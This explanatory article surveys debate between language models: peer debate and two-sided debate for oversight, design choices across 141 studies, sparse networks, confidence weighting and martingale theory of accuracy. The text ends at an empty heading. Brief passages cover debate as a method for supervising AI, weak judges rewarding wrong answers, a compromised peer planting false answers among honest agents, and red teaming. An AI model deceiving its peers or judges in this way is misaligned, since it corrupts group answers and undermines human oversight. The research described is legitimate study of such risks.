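# Debate between language models: how it is set up, what it improves, and its use with search in adversarial settings

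## What a debate between language models is

In a debate between language models, several copies of one model, or several different models, exchange arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. Researchers use debate for two purposes. In peer debate, the models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own to reach a better joint answer. In two-sided debate, two models argue for opposing answers to help a judge, who may be a person or another model, make a better decision.

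Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate, so they defined it themselves as two or more AI agents discussing the same task over several rounds in which they can oppose one another. This definition excludes a single model criticising its own work, one-way feedback, and teams in which each model handles a separate part of a job.

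### Models, tokens and votes

A language model is a program that continues text. Anthropic's *Glossary*, a reference page from the developer of the Claude models, describes the initial training as learning to predict the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 characters of English. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and researchers usually count tokens to compare how much computation two methods use.

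An agent in a debate is a running instance of a language model together with its context, which is the text the instance works from. Two agents that run on the same model differ only in their contexts. They have no private channel between them. For one agent to "read" another's argument, an ordinary program copies the argument into the first agent's context and asks for a new answer.

Identical agents can still disagree because their text is generated partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software randomly picks one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. One unusual pick early in a calculation can change the steps that follow.

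Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, often doesn't remove the variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI lab Thinking Machines asked one model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because of the load on the server. The number of requests a server handles together changes the order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the rounding errors and occasionally changes which token is ranked most likely. Some users also can't choose the temperature, because Anthropic rejects any value other than the default for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

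This variation has a use. If one model gives many answers to the same question, a researcher can take the most frequent one. That is a majority vote, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, gave the single-model version the name self-consistency. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

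the answer $a$ that occurs most often. With 40 answers per question, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

The vote works because such problems have only one right number and many possible wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the case of a model that reasons correctly only 30% of the time. Out of ten answers, three would then be right, and the right number would still win if no wrong number appeared more than twice among the other seven. As the number of answers grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for a biography or an essay unless someone first defines what counts as agreement.

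A vote can only choose among answers the agents have already given, because the agents don't exchange arguments. Debate might do more, since an agent that reads a good argument can change its answer, but it also uses more tokens. If three agents write 200 tokens each, a vote takes 600 written tokens. A second round of debate adds another 600, and each agent first reads all three earlier answers, which adds 1,800 tokens of reading across the three agents. With the same amount of writing, the vote could have had six answers instead of three. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same amount of a stated resource, usually tokens.

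### Two purposes and where they came from

Two-sided debate, the older idea, began as a proposal for supervising AI systems. People train these systems partly by judging what they do, but some answers are too hard for a person to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game to help people judge them. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

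Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading halfway might well pick the wrong destination. But the judge only has to weigh the one line of objection and reply that the opponents chose to argue, rather than everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

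The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They supported the claim in theory with an analogy to computational complexity, but treated whether it holds in a given setting as a question for experiment. They intended the game mainly as a training method. Agents that have learned to win it should give honest answers from the start, so in everyday use the debate could stop once they have answered.

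Recent experiments vary the basic setup. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares debate between two equally capable systems with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution and let a second agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Its verdict could serve as a training signal for the stronger model, so a judge that approves wrong answers teaches the stronger model to produce them.

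Peer debate dates from 2023 and was not designed for such a supervisor. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce arithmetic mistakes and invented facts. Several copies of one model answered a question, then a program showed each copy the others' answers and prompted it to update its own, and the cycle repeated. This did better than a single answer in their tests, and better than a majority vote where they could run one.

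The other founding paper of peer debate, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023), assigns one debater the affirmative side and another the negative, but tells both that "our objective is to find the correct answer". A judge, also a language model, ends the exchange once a solution appears, or extracts one if time runs out. Liang and colleagues used opposing sides because a model that is confident in an answer tends to repeat it when asked to reflect on it.

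One problem from Liang and colleagues shows how a model can fail to correct itself. A circle of radius $r$ that rolls once around a circle of radius $3r$ revolves 4 times, because its centre travels $8\pi r$ around a circle of radius $4r$, and each revolution covers $2\pi r$. A model that reviewed its own work confirmed the tempting but wrong answer of 3, the ratio of the circumferences, while the debater told to disagree found the extra revolution. On the 200 trick questions that Liang and colleagues collected, voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 28.0% to 29.5%, as one would expect if most of the wrong answers come from the same mistake.

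Either kind of debate can include a judge, so the two differ in their purpose. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) likewise distinguishes debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. A peer debate succeeds if the group's final answer is right more often than the same resources would have achieved without discussion. A two-sided debate succeeds if the judge decides correctly more often than when working alone or listening to a single advocate. A debate could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other, for instance when two excellent debaters leave a weak judge more confused than before.

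### A worked example: the treasure chest

Du and colleagues illustrated peer debate with a word problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are in the chest? There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, so the total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

In round 1, two agents answered independently. Agent 2 did the calculation above and got 595. Agent 1 used $x$ for the number of rubies, although the question gives that number, and wrote the number of emeralds as $2(x - 35)$, which subtracts the 35 in the wrong place. It got a total of $3x + 105$ with $x$ unknown, so it tried values of $x$, chose 40 without justification, and answered 225.

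For round 2, the program copied each agent's reply into the other's context and asked for an updated response. Agent 1 received a complete and correct solution, while Agent 2 received a page of trial and error. Agent 2 kept its answer of 595 but didn't repeat the calculation or point out where the other solution went wrong. Agent 1 corrected only part of its answer. It adopted the figure of 140 rubies and wrote out the subtraction. It also described the mistake about the emeralds in the solution that had reached 225, which was its own, but then made a version of that mistake again, calculating 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and a total of 560.

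In round 3 both agents wrote that they agreed with the agent who had found 140 rubies and 595 gems. Neither mentioned the emeralds.

Agent 1 may have been persuaded, having seen that twice 140 is 280, or it may have dropped 560 because its peer had now answered 595 twice. The second would be conformity, which means adopting an answer because one's peers hold it, whatever their reasons. Agent 1's last reply would read the same in either case, because it skips the number of emeralds, the only step still in dispute.

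Agents can agree on a wrong answer even when they write out their calculations. In another debate from the same paper, a concertgoer reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true figure by 20%. Agent 1 solved $1.2x = 48$ and correctly answered 40. Agent 2 took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In round 2, Agent 1 called the other solution incorrect, but then multiplied 48 by 0.8 and got 38.4 itself. By round 3, both agents had rounded to 38 and agreed on that answer.

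Copying cannot explain every case. Du and colleagues also paired ChatGPT with Bard, a Google model, on a problem about an interrupted download. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes and Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160, which neither had proposed. Even so, ChatGPT might have caught the error on a second attempt without a peer, and the 560 in the gem problem was also a new answer.

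To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the debate, not just read the transcript. They could show Agent 1 the number 595 without the working, show it a wrong number with equally fluent working, or ask it again. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Answer Sharing* that the standard procedure makes the problem more likely, because every agent sees the others' answers but none is assigned to find a particular peer's error and explain it. The gem debate fits that description, since nobody told Agent 1 what to do with the 35.

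### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Work on debate uses the word "adversarial" for three different situations, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

"Adversarial" can refer to the opponents in a two-sided debate, where conflict is part of the design. Both debaters try to win, the judge knows this, and each debater checks the other. No one has to be malicious, although one debater may have to defend a false answer.

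It can also refer to a dishonest member of a group that is supposed to cooperate. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) studies one compromised participant among honest ones, a realistic risk when a system uses output from models that someone else runs. The honest agents get no warning. If Agent 2 in the gem problem had been trying to plant a false total, Agent 1 would have received its reply with the same request to use it as additional information, and no judge would have been checking for deception.

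Finally, in red teaming, a tester tries to make a model fail so that its developers can fix the failure. The tester may be a person or another model, and may continue over many turns, choosing each message based on the last reply. The model under test often has no peers or judge to help it. The tester can use debate to choose the next message, and the defenders can use it to check a reply before it is sent.

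## How debates are set up: a review of 141 studies and tests of single design choices

The treasure-chest debate, with its two agents and three rounds, followed a procedure that most studies of peer debate share. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, write it out for a group of any size. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, the steps are:

1. In round 1, each agent $i$ receives the question $q$ and writes a reply $x_i^1$, which contains its reasoning and an answer.
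2. A program copies the replies into the contexts of the agents that may see them. Agent $i$ receives the replies of a set of peers, $N_i$. In the standard procedure, $N_i$ contains all the other $K-1$ agents.
3. The program sends every agent a revision prompt, which asks it to reconsider its answer in light of those replies, and each agent writes a new reply.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until round $T$.
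5. The program extracts the answers from the last round and returns the most frequent one.

If $F$ stands for one call to the model with the revision prompt, steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$x_i^{t+1} = F\left(q,\; x_i^t,\; \{x_j^t : j \in N_i\}\right).$$

All agents revise at once, so a reply in round 3 responds only to replies from round 2. Zhu and colleagues use five agents and five rounds. The group writes 25 replies, and its members read a peer's reply $K(K-1)(T-1) = 80$ times, where $K$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the number of rounds. Ten agents would write twice as many replies but read a peer's reply 360 times, so several of the experiments below try to reduce how much each agent reads.

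The revision prompt usually lets the agent decide how to use its peers' replies. Bao and colleagues tested a more specific task. Between steps 2 and 3, each agent wrote a separate message to every peer about that peer's reasoning, in which it could support a step, correct it or ask about it. With four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B and five rounds, this raised the accuracy of the final vote from 29.6% to 34.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 52.9% to 56.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Rewording the revision prompt without adding the messages raised accuracy to only 30.0% and 54.7%. The four agents write 12 messages before each of the four revisions, so a debate takes 68 calls to the model instead of 20. Bao and colleagues report that the messages still helped in an experiment that controlled for the number of calls.

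### What the review counted

Motger and colleagues sort the design choices in a debate into three groups: who takes part, how the participants interact and how they reach agreement. Some of the 141 studies test more than one design, so the counts cover 151 designs.

| Choice | Most common option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Same model for every agent, 81.5% | Different models, 27.8% |
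| Personas | Different for each agent, 53.6% | Same for all, 44.4% |
| Connections | Everyone reads everyone, 72.2% | A structured network such as a ring or star, 23.2%; separate groups, 3.3% |
| Changes to the connections | None during the debate, 88.7% | Some, 9.9% |
| Content of messages | Full replies, 86.1% | Summaries, 10.6% |
| Timing | All at once, 47.0% | In turn, 42.4%; a mixture, 8.0% |
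| Who decides | The debaters together, 52.3% | A judge, 39.1%; debaters first, then a judge if needed, 4.0% |
| Decision rule | Majority vote, 46.4% | Consensus, 20.6%; a judge's evaluation of the arguments, 13.4%; scores, 10.3%; weighted vote, 5.2%; average, 4.1% |

The decision-rule percentages cover only the 97 designs that have an explicit rule. The two percentages for models add up to more than 100% because some designs combine or compare both options.

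Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers arrived at the usual way for agents to interact "by convention rather than through systematic comparison". Most debates connect every agent to every other, pass on full replies and carry over no memory from earlier debates, but few studies check whether another arrangement would work better. The 72.2% figure for full connection somewhat overstates how often researchers chose it, because it includes all two-agent debates, which allow almost no alternative.

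The counts also depend on how the studies were found. Motger and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of published research, for "multi-agent debate", kept 11 papers and then followed citations in both directions. They found 118 of the 141 studies among later papers that cite ones they already had. A paper that cites an earlier debate study may well borrow its set-up, so the sample could make the field look more uniform than it is. The search ended in July 2025 and missed all work from 2026.

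A review like this can show which designs researchers have tried or neglected, but not which works best. Two studies may differ in a dozen design choices, as well as in their models and questions, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to any one of these. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), which used an AI research assistant to find papers, has the same problem. It reports that groups of agents often outperform single agents. This fairly describes many published results, but adding up favourable papers doesn't correct for weak comparisons within them or for failed experiments that nobody published. To learn what one design choice does, a researcher has to vary it and keep everything else the same.

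### Participants: models, roles and personas

A persona is a description in an agent's prompt, such as a background, a personality or a position to defend. One phishing detector in the review has separate agents inspect a website's address, code, text and brand. But Motger and colleagues cite a study that found personas alone might not produce distinct reasoning, and that therefore also gave each agent its own method.

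Besides the debaters, 38.4% of the designs have a judge, 21.9% a summariser, 17.2% a leader who manages the discussion and 6.0% a verifier who checks facts or results. The debate by Liang and colleagues about the rolling circle has a judge and assigns positions to the debaters.

ReConcile, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the participants equal but draws them from different models. Each model gives an answer with a confidence score, reads the others' answers and scores, and revises its own. A vote that gives more weight to confident agents then decides the final answer.

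Mixed groups make it harder to tell why a debate succeeded, since adding a new model changes both the variety of views and the strength of the group. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) examined such factors one by one with logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, a knave or a spy. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of those two is truthful. Rachel and Violet are knights and Olivia is a knave, so the fourth character, Peter, is the spy.

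Three agents first assign a role to every character on their own. They then discuss the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent may change its mind about that character. The final solution comes from a majority vote on each role, with a separate model to break ties. The default group combined a strong, a middling and a weak model: GPT-5 nano, Qwen Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues varied six factors, with 100 puzzles per setting:

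- the number of agents
- the models in the group
- whether agents could see one another's confidence
- the order in which they discussed the characters
- whether they went through the characters once or twice
- the size of the puzzle

After discussion, the group completely solved 69% of the four-character puzzles, up from 17% in the initial vote, and 36% of the eight-character puzzles, up from 3%. But the initial vote was a very weak baseline. In the four-character puzzles, the average agent solved 35% on its own, twice as many as the vote did. This could happen if two weaker agents regularly outvoted a strong one. If so, much of the improvement may have come from the weaker agents adopting the strong agent's solutions, and comparing the group with its best member would be more informative.

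The choice of models mattered most. Groups of strong models did best, and changes to the procedure hardly helped three copies of a weak model. A mixed group of strong models (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did slightly better than three copies of GPT-5 nano. Wu and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the two added models may simply have been better at the puzzles.

Wu and colleagues also ran a regression over 745 debates to estimate how each factor relates to the final share of correct roles, with the others held constant. Each extra percentage point of accuracy in the first answers was associated with a final share 0.6 points higher. An additional agent was associated with an increase of 6.6 points, but the researchers enlarged the group by adding their strongest model, so this figure reflects both group size and model strength. Groups that began without a clear majority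 finished 8.5 points higher than otherwise similar groups, so some early disagreement seems to be useful.

Visible confidence, the order of discussion and a second pass had no statistically significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. For example, the estimated gain from visible confidence is 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points.

A single model can also produce early disagreement. Zhu and colleagues had one model write ten first answers, then chose five to start the debate, each time preferring an answer that wasn't yet in the selection. Suppose eight of the ten answers agree and the other two differ from them and from each other. The selected five would include both unusual answers and three of the eight, so the majority's share would fall from 80% to 60%. This helps if one of the unusual answers is right, but it can weaken a correct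 majority.

The selection raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. The final accuracy of Qwen's debates rose from 84.7% to 92.0% on grade-school mathematics but fell from 33.9% to 33.4% on GPQA. The method also needs five more first answers than a standard debate, and a majority vote could have used those extra answers too.

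### Interaction: who reads what, and when

Full connection is the most expensive arrangement, and the obvious question is how much of it a group needs. Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, described a network by its density, the share of possible links that exist. For $|V|$ agents with $|E|$ two-way links, it is

$$D = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}.$$

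Six agents have 15 links and a density of 1 when they are fully connected. In a ring, each agent reads only its two neighbours, so there are six links and the density is 2/5. An argument then needs three revisions to reach the agent on the opposite side.

Li and colleagues had six copies of GPT-3.5 answer 100 questions from each of two mathematics sets. They used the same first-round answers for every network, so no network could do better just because it started with better answers.

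| Density | Accuracy, algebra | Accuracy, grade-school problems | Input tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full connection) | 64.0% | 84.5% | – |
| 4/5 | 67.5% | 83.5% | 13–15% |
| 3/5 | 63.0% | 86.5% | 29% |
| 2/5 (ring) | 66.0% | 84.5% | 42–44% |

Accuracy has no clear relation to density, and with 100 questions, a one-point difference is a single question. The results suggest that a group can drop more than half of its links without an obvious loss of accuracy, but they don't show that sparse networks are more accurate. The result was similar in a larger test, where Mistral 7B judged, in 500 cases, which of two chatbot replies people had found more helpful. It matched people's choices 66.6% of the time in a ring and 65.5% with full connection, and the ring used 53.5% fewer input tokens.

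Some networks give certain agents more links than others. Li and colleagues got better results in these networks when they put the stronger models in the best-connected positions. The extreme case is a star, where one central agent collects the other agents' replies. Motger and colleagues note that this makes the result more consistent but creates a single point of failure.

A ring determines who reads whom before anyone has seen the question. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, instead redraw the network in every round. They score how useful agent $i$ should be to agent $j$ with a formula from management consulting for how far to trust a person:

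$$W_{i \to j} = \frac{C \times R \times I}{S}.$$

$C$ estimates the ability of agent $i$ from its model's size and amount of training data. $R$ is the average confidence agent $i$ has stated so far, and $I$ is how much its past replies have differed from those of agent $j$. $S$ counts the exchanges agent $i$ has missed, so agents that have taken part more often score higher. Agent $j$ then reads replies only from peers whose scores are at least average.

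Sun and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different family, on eight sets of 100 questions. On average, full connection scored 60.5%, a sparse network without the formula scored 62.7%, and a sparse network with the formula scored 69.4%. A sparse network based on the agents' own confidence, used as a stand-in for ReConcile's approach, scored 62.1%. The choice of peers thus made more difference than the number of links. The method also cut the text each agent had to read by up to 71%.

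The studies in the review are most evenly divided on whether agents reply all at once or in turn. Agents that reply at once can work in parallel, and none influences the others within a round. When agents speak in turn, later speakers can respond immediately, but the first speaker may set the direction for the rest. ChatEval, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2023 to evaluate text, has three debaters with different personas. In one version they speak in a fixed order, and in another they reply simultaneously. A third version adds a summariser to the simultaneous one. All three versions end with a vote for categorical evaluations or an average for numerical ones.

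Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared different kinds of timing with the same models and prompts. Three open models with 3 to 21 billion parameters forecast how world events would affect a measure of US inflation. They discussed 20 events over two rounds, with five runs per event, under four arrangements:

- Same-round reading: agents spoke in turn and read what others had already written in that round.
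- Previous-round reading: agents read only the replies from the round before.
- Judge-led debate: agents read the previous round, but a judge model also scored them, tended to let the better ones speak earlier and silenced the worst.
- No contact: agents never read one another's replies.

Agents explicitly took a position on a named peer in 32% of their turns with same-round reading and 28% with previous-round reading, a difference that could be due to chance. The setups differed more clearly in how far the forecasts converged. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the spread between forecasts disappeared, judge-led debate scored 0.65, same-round reading 0.43 and previous-round reading 0.36.

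However, agents with no contact scored 0.33. The scale counts any growth in the spread as zero, so even random changes produce a positive average. Neither form of ordinary debate did significantly better than the agents with no contact. Part of the judge-led result may also come from silencing an agent, if that agent would have given the most extreme forecast. Zargari Marandi didn't measure accuracy, so a group could score well by converging on a bad forecast.

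Another way to reduce reading is to select messages by their content. In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had an extra model instance read all the replies before each revision and list the agents that disagreed most with the majority and with one another. The program then forwarded those agents' replies word for word. The debaters also saw the current majority answer and an uncertainty score for each reply, calculated from the probabilities the model had assigned to the answer's tokens.

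Nguyen and colleagues tested groups of four agents on six sets of questions, using four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 2.1 to 9.7 points higher than with standard debate. They report the best result from two rounds for each debate method, so all the absolute figures are somewhat inflated.

The largest gain came with Qwen2.5-3B, but a closer test of that model on arithmetic raises doubts about the role of disagreement. Standard debate scored 46.3%, with large differences between runs, and the full method scored 79.7%. When the researchers told the filter to keep similar replies instead, accuracy still reached 73.0%, so about four-fifths of the gain didn't depend on a preference for disagreement. That part may have come from the extra information in the prompt or from having fewer messages to read. The filter removed about a third of the messages in this test,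 but less than a tenth with the smallest model.

### Agreement: votes, confidence and judges

The agents may still disagree after the last round. Agents working on mathematics or other questions with a definite answer usually vote, while judges are more common for open-ended tasks such as evaluating a text. Some groups continue until they reach consensus or a maximum number of rounds. Tillmann notes that papers don't always make clear whether "consensus" means that all agents agree or that most do.

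Tillmann also argues from Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no decision rule can be optimal. Arrow proved that no way of combining individual rankings into a common one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. But the theorem is about preferences, which have no correct ranking. If a question has a right answer, researchers can compare how often each rule produces it.

A confidence-weighted vote, as in ReConcile, adds up the weights $w_i$ of the agents behind each answer:

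$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \, \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Suppose that in the concert problem, where the true audience was 40, two agents had answered 38 with a confidence of 0.35 each, and a third had answered 40 with a confidence of 0.8. A majority vote would return 38, but the weighted vote would return 40. The weighted vote can also overturn a correct majority if the agent that is wrong is the most confident. Sun and colleagues found that ReConcile's agents agreed more often than those of the other methods they tested, but its accuracy fluctuated from round to round. They attribute this to agents giving in to overconfident ones.

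Agents can also use confidence earlier, when they decide whose arguments to take seriously, but just showing them confidence scores seems to have little effect. Wu and colleagues found no significant effect in the logic puzzles. When Nguyen and colleagues added only the uncertainty scores to a standard debate, average accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues suggest two reasons for this: models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and they may not know how to use a peer's score. They therefore trained the agents to do both better. Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a number $w$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a correct answer and $z = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward for the rating was proportional to

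$$z \log w + (1 - z)\log(1 - w).$$

This penalises confident mistakes heavily. An agent that is right 70% of the time on a type of question earns the highest average reward by stating a confidence of 0.7. A further reward for correct answers after revision encouraged agents to consider their peers' scores when these were informative.

Training might improve a debate even without the confidence scores, so Zhu and colleagues also trained agents only to work out the best answer from their peers' replies. With the same selection of diverse first answers, the agents with confidence training did better in 15 of 16 comparisons across two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, by an average of 1.6 points. Some of the questions came from the same datasets as the training. On the two datasets kept out of training, the advantage ranged from 0.1 to 2.2 points.

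## What theory says debate can add

A peer debate ends in a vote, but the agents could also vote after round 1, before they have read each other's answers. Theorists therefore ask whether the exchange that follows round 1 makes the agents more likely to be right.

### Counting answers doesn't raise average accuracy

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, studied debate with a simple model. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After reading the previous round's replies, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each reply that gave that answer, including its own.

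Suppose five identical agents answer a question with two possible answers. Each starts with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If four of them answer correctly, all five agents' weights become 7 and 3, and their accuracy rises to 0.7. If only two answer correctly, the weights become 5 and 5, and accuracy falls to 0.5. On average, three of the five are right, so expected accuracy stays at 0.6.

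The same holds in general. Let $p$ be an agent's current probability of being right, $S$ its total weight, $n$ the number of replies it counts and $C$ the number of those that are right. Its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{pS + C}{S + n}.$$

Identical agents that all read one another have the same $p$, so the expected value of $C$ is $np$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair. Some debates improve the agents' answers and others make them worse, but over many debates the average agent is right as often in the last round as in the first.

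The accuracy of a majority vote does change. In the example, a vote on the first answers is right with probability 0.683. The table shows what this probability can be after one exchange.

| Right answers in round 1 | Probability | New accuracy per agent | Accuracy of the next vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.683 |
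| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.942 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 0.667 |

The vote gets slightly worse because the agents' errors are no longer independent. An unlucky first round lowers the accuracy of all five, so they are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

With starting weights of 2 and 3, each agent is right with probability 0.4, and the exchange raises the accuracy of the vote from 0.317 to 0.333 instead of lowering it. The exchange moves the vote's accuracy towards that of a single agent, which does harm when the majority is usually right and helps when it is usually wrong.

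Voting has no such limit. Choi and colleagues also prove that the vote's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of independent agents grows, provided each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other answer.

### How well the counting model fits

The proof requires each agent to be, on average, as accurate as the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a ring may not. In Choi and colleagues' example, four agents in a ring each start with weights of 1 and 1. If only one answers correctly, that agent and its two neighbours move to an accuracy of 2/5, while the agent on the opposite side, which saw three wrong answers, moves to 1/5. Its neighbours are now more accurate than it is, so its own accuracy should rise in the next exchange. The ring's average accuracy still stays constant, because every agent has the same number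 of readers.

In a star network, by contrast, the other agents all read the central one, so the group's average can rise if the central agent is much better than the rest. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that strong models help more in well-connected positions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) goes further by giving one leader control of the answer, while supporting agents send it criticisms. It proves that this arrangement improves accuracy on average under specific assumptions about the agents.

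Choi and colleagues checked their prediction by tracking the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed at about 80% on medical exam questions and 79% on a test of everyday reasoning, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. They also repeated single rounds of a sparse debate on formal logic five times from the same starting point, and average accuracy moved by at most 2.3 points.

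The five-round comparison seems to begin after the first exchange, so it may leave out the largest change in accuracy. Qwen solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems alone, but the debating agents averaged only 54.0% in the first round listed. If the exchange caused that drop, accuracy is flat in the later rounds only because it had already fallen.

The counting assumption matters more than the shape of the network. In the treasure-chest debate, an agent that only counts answers would have weighted the complete calculation and the trial and error equally. The theorem therefore shows that agents gain nothing on average by following one another's answers, but it doesn't cover what they might gain from one another's reasons, which the model leaves out. Zhu and colleagues, who build on the model, acknowledge that it reduces an agent's update to counting and omits any further thinking the agent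 does on its own.

For debate to do better, agents have to switch to right answers more often than the number of agents already giving those answers would predict. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this by using an answer key to stop agents from changing their answers once they were correct. This raised the accuracy of the final vote on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds. A real debate has no answer key, so the agents need some other sign of which answers are right.

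### Confidence, peer prediction and open-ended tasks

Confidence could help agents tell which answers are right. Zhu and colleagues prove that if agents weight each answer by its author's confidence, and confident answers are right more often, expected accuracy rises from round to round. Suppose each right answer in the five-agent example adds 1.2 to the weights and each wrong answer adds 0.8. After one exchange, expected accuracy per agent rises from 0.6 to 0.643, and the accuracy of the vote reaches 0.735.

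Zhu and colleagues compared their debate with an unweighted vote. A confidence-weighted vote could use the same scores without any debate, so a test of whether the exchange helps would have to compare debate with that vote.

They also prove that starting with more varied answers makes a correct result more likely, but the proof assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows. Their data support this only weakly. Over 26,624 debates per model, the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

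Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, look for a different sign. They assume that an agent who knows the right answer to a trick question often also knows which mistake the others will make. Each agent therefore states its own beliefs and privately predicts the average belief of its peers. A better prediction earns a higher score, and the program multiplies the agent's influence by an amount that grows exponentially with the score:

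$$S_i = 1 - \lVert \hat{q}_i - \bar{Q}_{-i} \rVert^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{\eta S_i}.$$

Here $\hat{q}_i$ is agent $i$'s prediction, $\bar{Q}_{-i}$ is what its peers actually believe on average, and $\eta$ sets how quickly influence changes.

Suppose two of three agents are 90% sure of a wrong answer and expect everyone to agree with them. The third is 90% sure of the right answer and correctly predicts that the others will be wrong. The third agent scores 1, and the other two each score 0.68. If $\eta = 1$ and beliefs don't change, the third agent has more influence than the other two combined after three rounds, so the group switches to the right answer.

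The proof assumes that the agent with the right answer understands the others' error. But an agent with an unusual wrong answer may also know that nobody shares it. If the other two agents were right, the same scoring rule would give this dissenter control, and its wrong answer would replace the correct majority answer.

Liu and colleagues also argue that standard debate does better than Choi and colleagues' result suggests, since it scored 22.1% on questions where voting scored only 14.0%. But they chose questions that a single agent consistently got wrong, which favors almost any method that moves a group away from its first answer. Even the counting model predicts some improvement over a vote on such questions, as the example with an accuracy of 0.4 shows. They also say that Choi and colleagues' result depends on independent errors, which isn't quite right, because the expected number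 of correct replies is $np$ even if the agents' errors are correlated.

Open-ended writing has no fixed list of answers to count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the martingale result therefore doesn't apply to creative tasks, where a judge scores each text on a continuous scale. Choi and colleagues suggest that agents might count groups of similar texts instead of fixed answers. If the martingale result doesn't apply, debate may improve a story, but the theory doesn't show that it will.

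### New information and better use of old information

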